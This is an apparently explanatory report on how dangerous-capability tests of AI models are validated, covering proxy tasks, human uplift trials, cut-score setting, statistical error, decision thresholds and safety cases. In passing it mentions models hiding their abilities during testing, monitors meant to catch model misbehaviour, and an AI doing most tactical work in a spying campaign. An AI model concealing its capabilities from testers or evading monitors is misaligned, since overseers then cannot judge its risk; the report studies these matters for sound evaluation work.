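If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in much the same order. But agreement alone is weak evidence, because both tests may be measuring something more general. Psychologists therefore also check that a test agrees less with tests of other things.

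Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied this check to ten categories of harm. A category passed if model rankings on it correlated more strongly between benchmarks than with rankings on other categories within the same benchmark. Only four categories passed, all by small margins. For fraud, the average rank correlation was 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 with other categories within the same benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so two benchmarks meant to measure privacy can rank the same models very differently.

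The fraud result is less reassuring than it looks, because if models rank almost the same on fraud as on everything else, the benchmarks may be measuring a general readiness to refuse. Khan and Hadfield-Menell consider the analysis exploratory, partly because they matched categories by label, and prompts under the same label can differ. The equivalent check for the hacking test would be whether its scores correlate more closely with scores on other hacking tests than with scores on ordinary programming tests.

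### What a low score on a proxy rules out

Tests for dangerous abilities use a proxy, meaning a safer task that resembles the dangerous one or forms part of it. Let D mean that a model can do the dangerous task and P that it reaches the cut score on the proxy. A low score rules out the dangerous ability only if

D → P

Success on the proxy is necessary for the real task if every model that can do the real task also passes the proxy. To infer danger from a high score, the developer needs success on the proxy to be sufficient, meaning that every model that passes the proxy can also do the real task. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the other.

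The hypothetical hacking test measures a skill that may not be necessary for the harm. A model passes by exploiting software flaws in practice systems. A model that is bad at this might still get into a company's network by persuading an employee to hand over a password. Its low score would accurately measure its ability to exploit flaws but would not justify less concern. A low score on a proxy test is better evidence that a model lacks the capability of concern when the test reproduces a step that every route to the harm requires.

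To show that a high score is necessary for the dangerous ability, the developer has to show in practice that a model with the ability would rarely score below the line. Thresholds exist so that people can act before such models are in use, so the developer may have none to test. Human experts are a rough substitute. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A cut score at o3's level would have classified nearly all of these experts as incapable, although they presumably knew how to do the work. This suggests that a high score on such questions is not necessary for laboratory work, but it does not show that a model below that line would be dangerous, because people and models fail for different reasons.

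Lowering the cut score would reduce that problem, but leading models now score too high on many of these tests for the results to rule anything out. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI developers. It found that the developers relied most often on publicly described benchmarks and that these had all rapidly saturated, meaning that top models score so high that the tests barely distinguish them. The benchmarks also leave out many complications of real work, so it is unclear what high scores imply about weapons.

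### Human uplift trials

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare what they achieve. These trials are the nearest thing to outcome evidence for dangerous capabilities, since participants attempt work similar to the real task. They are also uncommon. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with a trial. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan.

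*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of language model assistance in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that stood in for work of concern in virology. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and 76 could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with models, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the group without them, a difference easily explained by chance.

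The benchmarks had suggested that models would help much more. But only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial provides little evidence about moderate effects. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have considerably reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues later pooled results across tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with access to models also tended to get further through the steps. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect for novices using those models, but it does little to rule out a smaller one.

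The trial is weaker evidence about current models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They found that the models had often given wrong advice at a planning stage that required no hands-on skill. This counts against some people's interpretation of the result, that hands-on skill was the real barrier. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. The reanalysis also shows that the scoring link can fail in an outcome trial, because the trial's records had credited many participants with getting the planning stage right when their notebooks showed otherwise.

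A trial conducted on computers had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices in biology, 47 of whom had a scientific or technical background. It compared participants who could use language models with participants who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, according to Scale Labs' summary of the study. The two trials are compatible because the computer-based one used benchmark tasks. It shows that novices can get much of the benefit of a model's knowledge on such tasks, but the evidence that these tasks predict success in a laboratory is weaker.

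The most recent randomised trial concerns AI research, another capability that company thresholds cover. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Since nobody worked without AI, the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the total effect of using AI.

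Even a trial with a clear result does not measure actual harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Trials with novices also provide little evidence about whether a model crosses thresholds like Anthropic's higher one, which concerns work that only experts can do.

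Trials take too long to run on every new model, but they could more practically be used to calibrate faster tests. Researchers could run trials with several models of different strength and see whether benchmark scores predict how much each one helps. A single trial on one generation of models cannot establish that relationship. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a new project on how benchmark scores relate to what people can do in a real laboratory.

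### Supported and assumed links

Scoring is usually the best documented link in the validity argument. Developers tend to say how they graded a test, and outsiders can rerun public benchmarks, which is how Khan and Hadfield-Menell showed that scorers disagree. Support for generalisation is less consistent, because researchers can easily report the number of tasks but few draw them at random from a defined population. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in 17.1% of benchmarks.

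Extrapolation and the link to the construct usually rest on assumption. In the same review, 53.4% of articles offered some evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The evidence is stronger for biology than for most areas because of the uplift trials. It is weaker for loss of control. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Companies have private tests for some of these, but outsiders can check only what the companies choose to publish.

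Claims that a low score rules out a capability have the weakest support. They require evidence that testers drew out nearly everything the model could do and that no model could do the real task while failing the proxy, and published evaluations seldom establish either. A developer could supply part of this evidence by publishing how scores changed as testers worked harder to draw out the model's abilities, and by naming the stage of the real task that the test reproduces.

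## Justifying the cut score and the decision rule

Even a perfect hacking test would only measure how capable each model is. It would not justify starting the duty to delay release at a score of 50% instead of 30% or 70%.

AI companies have mostly stated their thresholds in words. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the hacking thresholds in company safety frameworks and concluded that many have only weak links to evidence. One of the more precise thresholds comes from Magic, which builds coding models. A model meets it if, among other things, the model makes finding new software flaws at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. But the threshold does not specify what score on a 200-task test corresponds to a tenfold saving, so somebody still has to choose the cut score.

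### How examiners choose a cut score

Examiners have been choosing cut scores for decades, and researchers have proposed more than 30 ways of doing it, according to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*. In the Angoff method, one of the most popular, expert judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate that candidate's chance of getting each question right. Judges who struggle with this can picture 100 such candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly. The average of all the estimates becomes the cut score.

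Other methods start from people who have taken the test. In the contrasting-groups method, assessors watch each candidate and judge their overall performance a pass or a fail, separately from the score. The cut score goes where the score distributions of the two groups cross. The borderline-group method sets the cut score at the average score of the candidates assessors considered borderline.

These methods can produce very different cut scores. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues tried the methods on a test in which physical therapy students help a patient move in bed, reported in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (2025). The Angoff method gave a cut score of 67.8%, contrasting groups gave 83.3% and the borderline group gave 86.1%. In an earlier class of 92 students, 91 would have passed under the lowest cut score and 56 under the highest.

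The assessors may have been judging something narrower than what the total score measures. Their verdicts followed students' results on 14 patient-safety items much more closely than they followed the total score, although this comparison rests on only 12 failures among the 85 students they assessed. One remedy is to set a separate, higher cut score for the essential items. A hacking test could also have one for the steps that matter most in a serious attack.

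Tappan and colleagues acknowledge that their spread is unusually wide. In *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, which concerns a treatment for newborns' lungs, the same three methods gave cut scores from 63.4% to 70.6%. Even that seven-point difference would change the outcome for many models near the cut score. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes setting a cut score as policy-making, not a mathematical technique.

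### Applying these methods to AI models

For the hacking test, the Angoff judges would be security experts. They would imagine a model just dangerous enough to justify a delay and estimate its chance of breaking into each of the 200 systems. Unlike teachers, who have met plenty of borderline students, these experts would have little experience of borderline-dangerous models.

Experts may also misjudge which tasks are hard for a model. *New Report*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, describes an analysis of 22 language models on a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may also have misjudged how hard the questions were for people, but either way an Angoff panel for AI would need to check its estimates against real results.

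The contrasting-groups method would require one group of models already known to be dangerous and another known to be harmless. For hacking, there are now a few candidates for the dangerous group. Jackson and colleagues describe a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A regulator could run the test on models that attackers have used in this way and on models too weak to help them much. But the dangerous group would be small, and a model may be missing from it only because attackers preferred another.

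People can serve as the known group. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, it treated a score on a set of virology questions with images as notable if it reached the experts' average of 0.221. Mythos Preview scored 0.574. But as with o3's virology result, a cut score set at the experts' average would put many of the experts below it.

### A score near the line

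Suppose a second model passes 96 of the 200 tasks, or 48%. This is below the cut score of 50%, so its developer may release it. The standard error is again about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 55%, and the model's expected score could easily be above the cut score.

That interval is too narrow if the tasks are related. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models for cultural values, cites a correction from survey statistics called the design effect:

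1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 200 tasks form 40 groups of five and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3. The variance triples, so the standard error grows by a factor of √3 to about 6.1 points, and the interval widens to between 36% and 60%. The test is then about as informative as 67 independent tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found corrections of this size in real benchmarks. On one with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. On another, it increased the standard error by only a tenth, so testers have to measure the effect for each test.

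Standard confidence intervals can be unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true answer. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. When a model fails every task, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, avoids this. For a model that fails all of 20 tasks, it runs from 0% to about 16%. A developer who cites total failure on a small test as proof of safety should report the interval's upper limit.

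Rerunning the same tasks narrows the interval only up to a point. In an example where task difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that a second attempt at every task cuts the variance by a third, and that unlimited attempts would cut it by two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of tasks. Narrowing the interval to two points either side of 48% would take about 2,400 independent tasks with one attempt per task.

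The rule must also specify how to treat a model whose interval includes 50%. If the regulator exempts only models whose whole interval lies below 50%, a model can pass at most 86 independent tasks and still be exempt. If it imposes the duty only when the whole interval lies above 50%, a model can pass 113 and still be exempt. The regulator cannot choose between these rules on statistical grounds alone, and the 95% level is itself a convention that ignores how serious either error would be.

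### Weighing misses against false alarms

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the regulator imposes the duty, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F, because the duty is a mistake only if the model is harmless. If it does not impose the duty, the expected cost is p × M. The duty should therefore apply when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

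which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm, the duty should apply whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

Doctors use the same rule. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10% and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. They point out that nobody can use a test to make a decision without such a threshold. If a patient's predicted risk is 40%, someone still has to decide whether 40% is high before acting on it.

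M should include only the harm that the duty would prevent. In another of their examples, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, so it is worth taking only if the patient's risk is above 10%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would fall to 5%. If the safeguards in the hacking rule would prevent only half the harm, M would fall from 19 to 9.5 times F and the threshold would rise to about 9.5%. It would rise further if criminals could switch to another model.

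### What a low score leaves

The regulator must convert a test result into a probability of danger before comparing it with the 5% threshold. The conversion requires the probability of danger before the test (the prior), the share of dangerous models that score above the cut score (sensitivity), and the share of harmless models that score below it (specificity).

Take a prior of 20%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The probability that a model scoring below the line is dangerous is

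(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.03

At 3%, the risk is below the threshold and the developer may release the model. Now suppose the testers used poor tools, so the test catches only 60% of dangerous models. The table shows what happens to 1,000 models in each case.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models above the line | 180 | 120 |
| Dangerous models below the line | 20 | 80 |
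| Harmless models above the line | 160 | 160 |
| Harmless models below the line | 640 | 640 |
| Share of low scorers that are dangerous | 20 of 660 (3%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

With weak elicitation, a model that scores low still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. This is more than twice the threshold, so the duty should apply despite the score. Weak elicitation would probably lower the scores of harmless models too, but the risk would still exceed the threshold. Even if every harmless model scored below the cut score, 80 of the 880 low scorers, or 9%, would be dangerous. With the original specificity, the test has to catch at least 83% of dangerous models before a low score can justify release.

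The weak test does worse than imposing the duty on every model without testing. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm and each miss as 19, the weak test causes 1,680 units per 1,000 models, the good test 540, and imposing the duty on every model 800. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing any medical test with treating everybody and treating nobody. The same comparison would show when a trigger score does more harm than good.

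The 3% is also an average over all the models below the line, including those that pass almost nothing, so the model that scored 48% is probably riskier than that. Suppose dangerous models' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 69%, harmless models' scores follow one with an average of 37%, and both have a standard deviation of 15 points, which reproduces the 90% and 80% in the example. A model scoring exactly 48% would then have about an 11% chance of being dangerous, even on the good test.

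On these assumptions, the cut score should be lowered to about 42%, where the probability of danger reaches 5%. This would raise sensitivity to about 96%, but it would impose the duty on 37% of harmless models instead of 20%. The contrasting-groups method would not produce this cut score, because it sets the cut where the two distributions cross, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

### Safety margins

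A safety margin places the cut score below the level at which testers expect danger to begin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how developers set this margin in months or in "effective compute", a measure of the computing effort behind a model. They then look for a test result that indicates the model is still that far from the dangerous level. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for safety margins.

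Delay in detection is one reason for a margin. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat a set of tests as giving a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, namely the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing a model that has gone a distance d past the threshold is

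e^(−r × d)

where r is the sensitivity of the tests. With r at 2, the tests miss 82% of models that are 0.1 units past the threshold, 37% of those 0.5 units past it and 14% of those a full unit past it. The units are arbitrary, and real dangers do not fall on a single scale. But the model illustrates why a line drawn exactly at the dangerous level will often catch models late.

A regulator needs evidence for the size of a margin. Suppose outside testers have usually added eight points to developers' hacking scores by using better tools, and models typically gain another five points from improved software before the next scheduled test. If 50% is the dangerous level, the cut score should be about 37%. An allowance for sampling error would lower it further. A regulator who derived the cut score from observed scores and costs should not add a margin for errors already included in those scores,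 because that would count them twice.

A margin would not catch a model that gets into networks by tricking employees, because the model could score far below any reasonable cut score on a test about software flaws.

Anthropic has erred on the side of caution without setting a numerical margin. It said it was hard to be fully confident whether Claude Mythos 5.1 met its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it treated the model as though it did and applied the safeguards. This avoids a dispute over the exact line. It works best when applying the safeguards to a model that may not need them adds little burden.

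### Evidence that a capability is absent

One genuine success shows that a model can break into a particular system, even if later attempts fail. One failure shows much less, since the elicitation may have been weak.

A claim that a high-scoring model is dangerous depends heavily on specificity. In the example, a high-scoring model has a 53% chance of being dangerous, and raising specificity from 80% to 95% would increase that to 82%. The same improvement would reduce a low-scoring model's chance of being dangerous only from 3.0% to 2.6%. A rule-out claim, that a low-scoring model is not dangerous, depends mainly on sensitivity, which is harder to measure because it requires dangerous models to test.

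To be 95% confident that a test catches more than 83% of dangerous models, a regulator would need to try it on at least 17 such models, and all of them would have to score above the line. A test that caught only 83% would still catch all 17 about 4% of the time. Versions of the same model would not count as separate cases. Testers could build substitutes for dangerous models by training models to hide a known ability, then check how often their methods recover it. However, a hidden ability created this way may be easier to find than one that arose naturally.

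Developers have to make rule-out claims with less evidence than this. Refusals had lowered Claude Mythos 5.1's scores on several biology tests, so Anthropic reported results from an earlier version without the usual safety training. That version also sometimes refused. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the higher weapons threshold, citing its weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that took expertise to catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* found that this conclusion depends mostly on failures in tests run by people.

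Such observations are more informative than a low score because they show what stops the model. They support a rule-out claim only if a skilled user could not work around the weaknesses. Anthropic's account gives some reason to think such a user could, since users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Anthropic had also disclosed that, late in testing Mythos Preview, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. It now puts less emphasis on whether individual tests rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall judgement of risk.

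### What the calculation cannot supply

The figure of 19 is an assumption about values as well as facts. Developers and the public are unlikely to agree on the ratio, because developers bear much of the burden of a false alarm and the public bears most of the harm from a miss. Company frameworks offer little help in setting it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

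In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest starting with an explicit limit on risk. A company might say that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would use this limit to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds because risk estimates are still unreliable. Stating the limit would at least make the value judgement about how much risk to accept visible.

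The prior is also open to dispute. Before testing, a developer might put the chance that a model is dangerous at 5% while a critic puts it at 50%, and there is no long record of similar models to settle the disagreement. Earlier versions of the model provide some evidence, but that evidence is weaker if the new version was trained differently. The error rates are at least as hard to establish, because there aren't enough known dangerous models to measure them on.

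Jackson and colleagues propose combining such evidence in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked factors with a probability attached to each. Their worked example is phishing, the use of messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. A network can break a vague question into smaller ones that researchers can study, and it can be updated as new evidence arrives. But it needs many more probabilities than the simple calculation, and some of them would be guesses.

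Rough inputs can still support a decision if the decision stays the same across their plausible range. With the good test and the original cut score, the rule favours release after a low score as long as a miss is less than 32 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio stays at 19, the rule favours release for any prior below about 30%. The developer should publish these limits and the evidence that the true values fall inside them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds while designing a test, because disputes do more damage once the results are in. The ratio and the prior should also be agreed on at that stage, because a developer could otherwise adjust them until the rule favoured release.

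## Safety cases and the place of test scores in them

Suppose a model scores 40% on the hacking test and its developer has a sound argument that the model could not break into real systems. The model might still be unsafe to release, because it could write convincing fraudulent emails or help someone make a toxin. A safety case addresses this wider question with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

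Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) describe the reasoning behind the approach in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety concluded that detailed rules had not worked. Companies complied without thinking and missed chances to reduce risk, and the rules took so long to make that they were often out of date when they took effect. A safety case requires the operator to identify its own hazards, control them and explain why the controls are adequate. Britain later extended the approach to offshore oil and gas, under 1992 regulations, and to the railways. It is also common in aviation, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence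 from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in one widely used notation.

A fixed cut score resembles the detailed rules that the committee criticised, because a developer can comply with it without considering what the test misses. Writing a safety case should force the developer to consider this. But safety cases can also become a formality, as the Nimrod Review found after a British military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006.

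### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. In the notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, the main claim is at the top, narrower claims support it, and evidence such as test results supports the narrowest ones. At each branching point, an argument explains why the lower claims are enough to support the one above. Goal Structuring Notation serves the same purpose, but calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and items of evidence "solutions". It also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Work on these arguments draws heavily on Toulmin, as Kane did, so a safety case and an interpretive argument have much the same structure.

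Two kinds of step matter most for AI tests. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. A developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable hacking risk because it poses none through any of the attack routes on a list. This argument needs a side-claim that the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, "the model is bad at finding software flaws" might become "the model failed a set of flaw-finding tasks". Here the side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason a step might fail, which is close to Toulmin's "rebuttal".

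### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this notation to hacking. Its writers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. The template sets out an inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already distinguished this argument from three others: that controls would stop the model from causing harm, that it can be trusted to behave well, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

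The template's top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would include similar branches for weapons and loss of control. The template leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable. It states the limit in words because Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably check a numerical limit.

The argument then separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Nobody can test in advance for an attack that hasn't been thought of, so for new kinds the developer has to show that it would monitor for them, revise the safety case if one appeared and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: harm might spread before the developer can respond, particularly if people have downloaded the model, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw it.

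For familiar attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer has to examine at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI model cannot enable even these attacks, the template treats harder ones as unlikely to be a concern.

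That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because a model can be more useful to an expert than to a novice. Skilled users are better at catching the errors of some models, such as Claude Mythos 5.1. Such a model might save a professional hacker weeks of work while failing to bring a non-expert up to an apprentice's level.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Both work like the tasks in the hypothetical hacking test. Thresholds on each set correspond to the abilities of different attackers, and ideally come from experiments in which people at each skill level attempt the tasks.

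The test results are at the bottom of the tree. The developer might test the model working alone or with some human help, or measure how well people do when they use it. Automated tests matter even when the attacker is a person, because someone with technical skills could build the model into an agent that achieves more than they could by chatting with it. The developer must also argue that the testers drew out the model's abilities. For capable attackers, this means improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. The template's defeater here is that a state might have a private database of software flaws that would make its fine-tuning more effective than the developer's. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this with conservative thresholds.

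### Where the template needs validity arguments

Most of the side-claims in the lower half of the tree are assumptions about what a score means. The table lists the main ones under the template's labels and pairs each with the closest part of the argument for a trigger score.

| Claim in the template | What the developer has to show | Part of the validity argument |
|---|---|---|
| C4.x and C5.1: the proxy tasks are adequate | A model that fails them could not help a non-expert attack infrastructure | Extrapolation, and the link from tasks to construct |
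| C5.2: the thresholds are adequate | Scores separate levels of help that matter to real attackers | Cut score |
| C6.x: the test set-ups fit the risk model | The tests cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Extrapolation |
| C7.1: the result is below the threshold | Nobody made a serious error in running or interpreting the test | Scoring |
| C7.x: testers drew out the model's abilities | More effort would not raise the score past the threshold, and the model is not hiding its ability | Rule-out claim |

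The template suggests supporting these claims with experiments, expert opinion and outside review. But it simply assumes that the tasks and the thresholds are the only aspects of proxy adequacy that matter, and that it has covered every important cause of weak elicitation. It also has no separate claim about generalisation, even though a model could score just below the apprentices' level by chance, and that level is an estimate from a sample of people.

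A validity argument supports an interpretation and use of a score, while a safety case supports the claim that a system is safe enough, with the score as one piece of evidence. Either can succeed when the other fails. The hacking test might be an excellent measure of the ability to exploit flaws, but the safety case could still fail because it omits attackers who trick employees. A safety case could also succeed despite a poor test if the developer relied on strong safeguards instead of a low score.

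Some trigger scores need a validity argument but no safety case. If a high score only obliges a developer to notify a regulator, nobody has to claim the model is safe, but someone still has to explain why that score justifies a report. A failed inability argument does not provide this explanation, because it shows only that the developer has not ruled out the danger, not whether the developer should notify a regulator, add safeguards or delay release.

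One version of the notation has an obvious place for the validity argument. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) separate a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the case. In their example, the measured claim is that software tests reached a specified level of coverage, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. A side-claim might require the engineers to measure coverage on the code that the computer actually runs. For the hacking test, the validity argument would cover the step from the measured claim that the model passed 80 of 200 tasks to the useful claim that it cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

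To judge how well evidence discriminates, Bloomfield and Rushby use measures such as the logarithm of

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

where E is the measured claim and C the useful one. In the earlier example with a good test, 80% of harmless models and 10% of dangerous ones scored below the line, so a low score was eight times as likely from a harmless model. With weak elicitation, 40% of dangerous models scored low and the ratio fell to two. A safety case that cited only the score would look the same in both situations.

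### Confidence in the whole argument

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, although they expect developers to be surer of some than of others. They suggest giving every claim a probability and carrying the probabilities up the tree. The simplest way is to multiply them. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% confident in each, the probability that all ten are true is

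0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the claims might be related in unknown ways, adding up the doubts is more cautious. Ten doubts of 5% add up to 50%, so the probability that all ten claims are true is at least 50%. Both figures can understate confidence in the conclusion, because a model may be harmless even if the argument that it is harmless contains a mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these calculations but no longer do so for general use. They found that confidence in the top claim always came out very low and depended little on the argument itself. Multiplying also ignores that two claims can support the same conclusion in different ways. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of going undetected by a benchmark and an independent 10% chance of going undetected by a human uplift trial, it has only a 1% chance of going undetected by both. But if testers used the same weak tools in both,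 or the model hid its abilities each time, the results would not be independent and the risk could be close to 10%.

Graydon and Holloway examined more elaborate methods for calculating confidence, 12 in all, and published a shorter version of their review in 2017. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used theories that represent uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Only two came with any empirical assessment. Researchers had mostly supported their methods with a worked example in which the answer looked reasonable. When Graydon and Holloway altered such examples, nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results.

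In one altered example, safety depended on having a complete list of hazards. Cutting confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. Methods that average confidence across claims have another problem, because splitting a claim can raise the average without any new evidence. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. An AI developer could likewise hide a weak claim about elicitation by dividing a well-supported claim about grading into many small ones.

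Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people should check an argument's logic and look for defeaters before calculating anything. Reviewers would reject the case with the 0.01% hazard list at that stage, before calculating the misleading total. On splitting claims, they say confidence in each part of a divided test campaign should be lower than in the whole, because each part contains less evidence. These are good answers to the counterexamples, but they depend on reviewers noticing weak claims and lowering their estimates appropriately. Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies showing that such numbers can be trusted, which a logical defence does not provide.

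Leaving the numbers out has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, with serious consequences. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on numerical estimates despite engineers' worries about its seals in cold weather. For AI tests, where many of the inputs would be guesses, the calculation seems most useful for finding which claims the conclusion depends on, and it is a poor basis for deciding that a model is, say, 93% certain to be safe.

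### Safety cases for more capable models

An inability argument works only while a model lacks the dangerous ability, so OpenAI could not make one for Astra at the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

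OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

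A report by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation should cover training for good behaviour, the isolation of models from other systems, and monitoring. Someone from another team writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If new information, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

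Test scores still matter in such a case, but they measure different things. The guidelines call for monitors with high recall, which catch a large share of misbehaviour. OpenAI would have to estimate that share by testing a monitor on known kinds of misbehaviour. A monitor that caught 99% of the test cases might still miss a kind of misbehaviour that the test left out. A developer that used the 99% figure to justify continuing a run would therefore need a validity argument for it, just as it would for a low hacking score.

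Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. These engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of how they designed it, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to begin the case with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing alarming. This makes the case unusually dependent on test scores. A developer who had also removed dangerous material from the training data would have some protection if a test proved poor.

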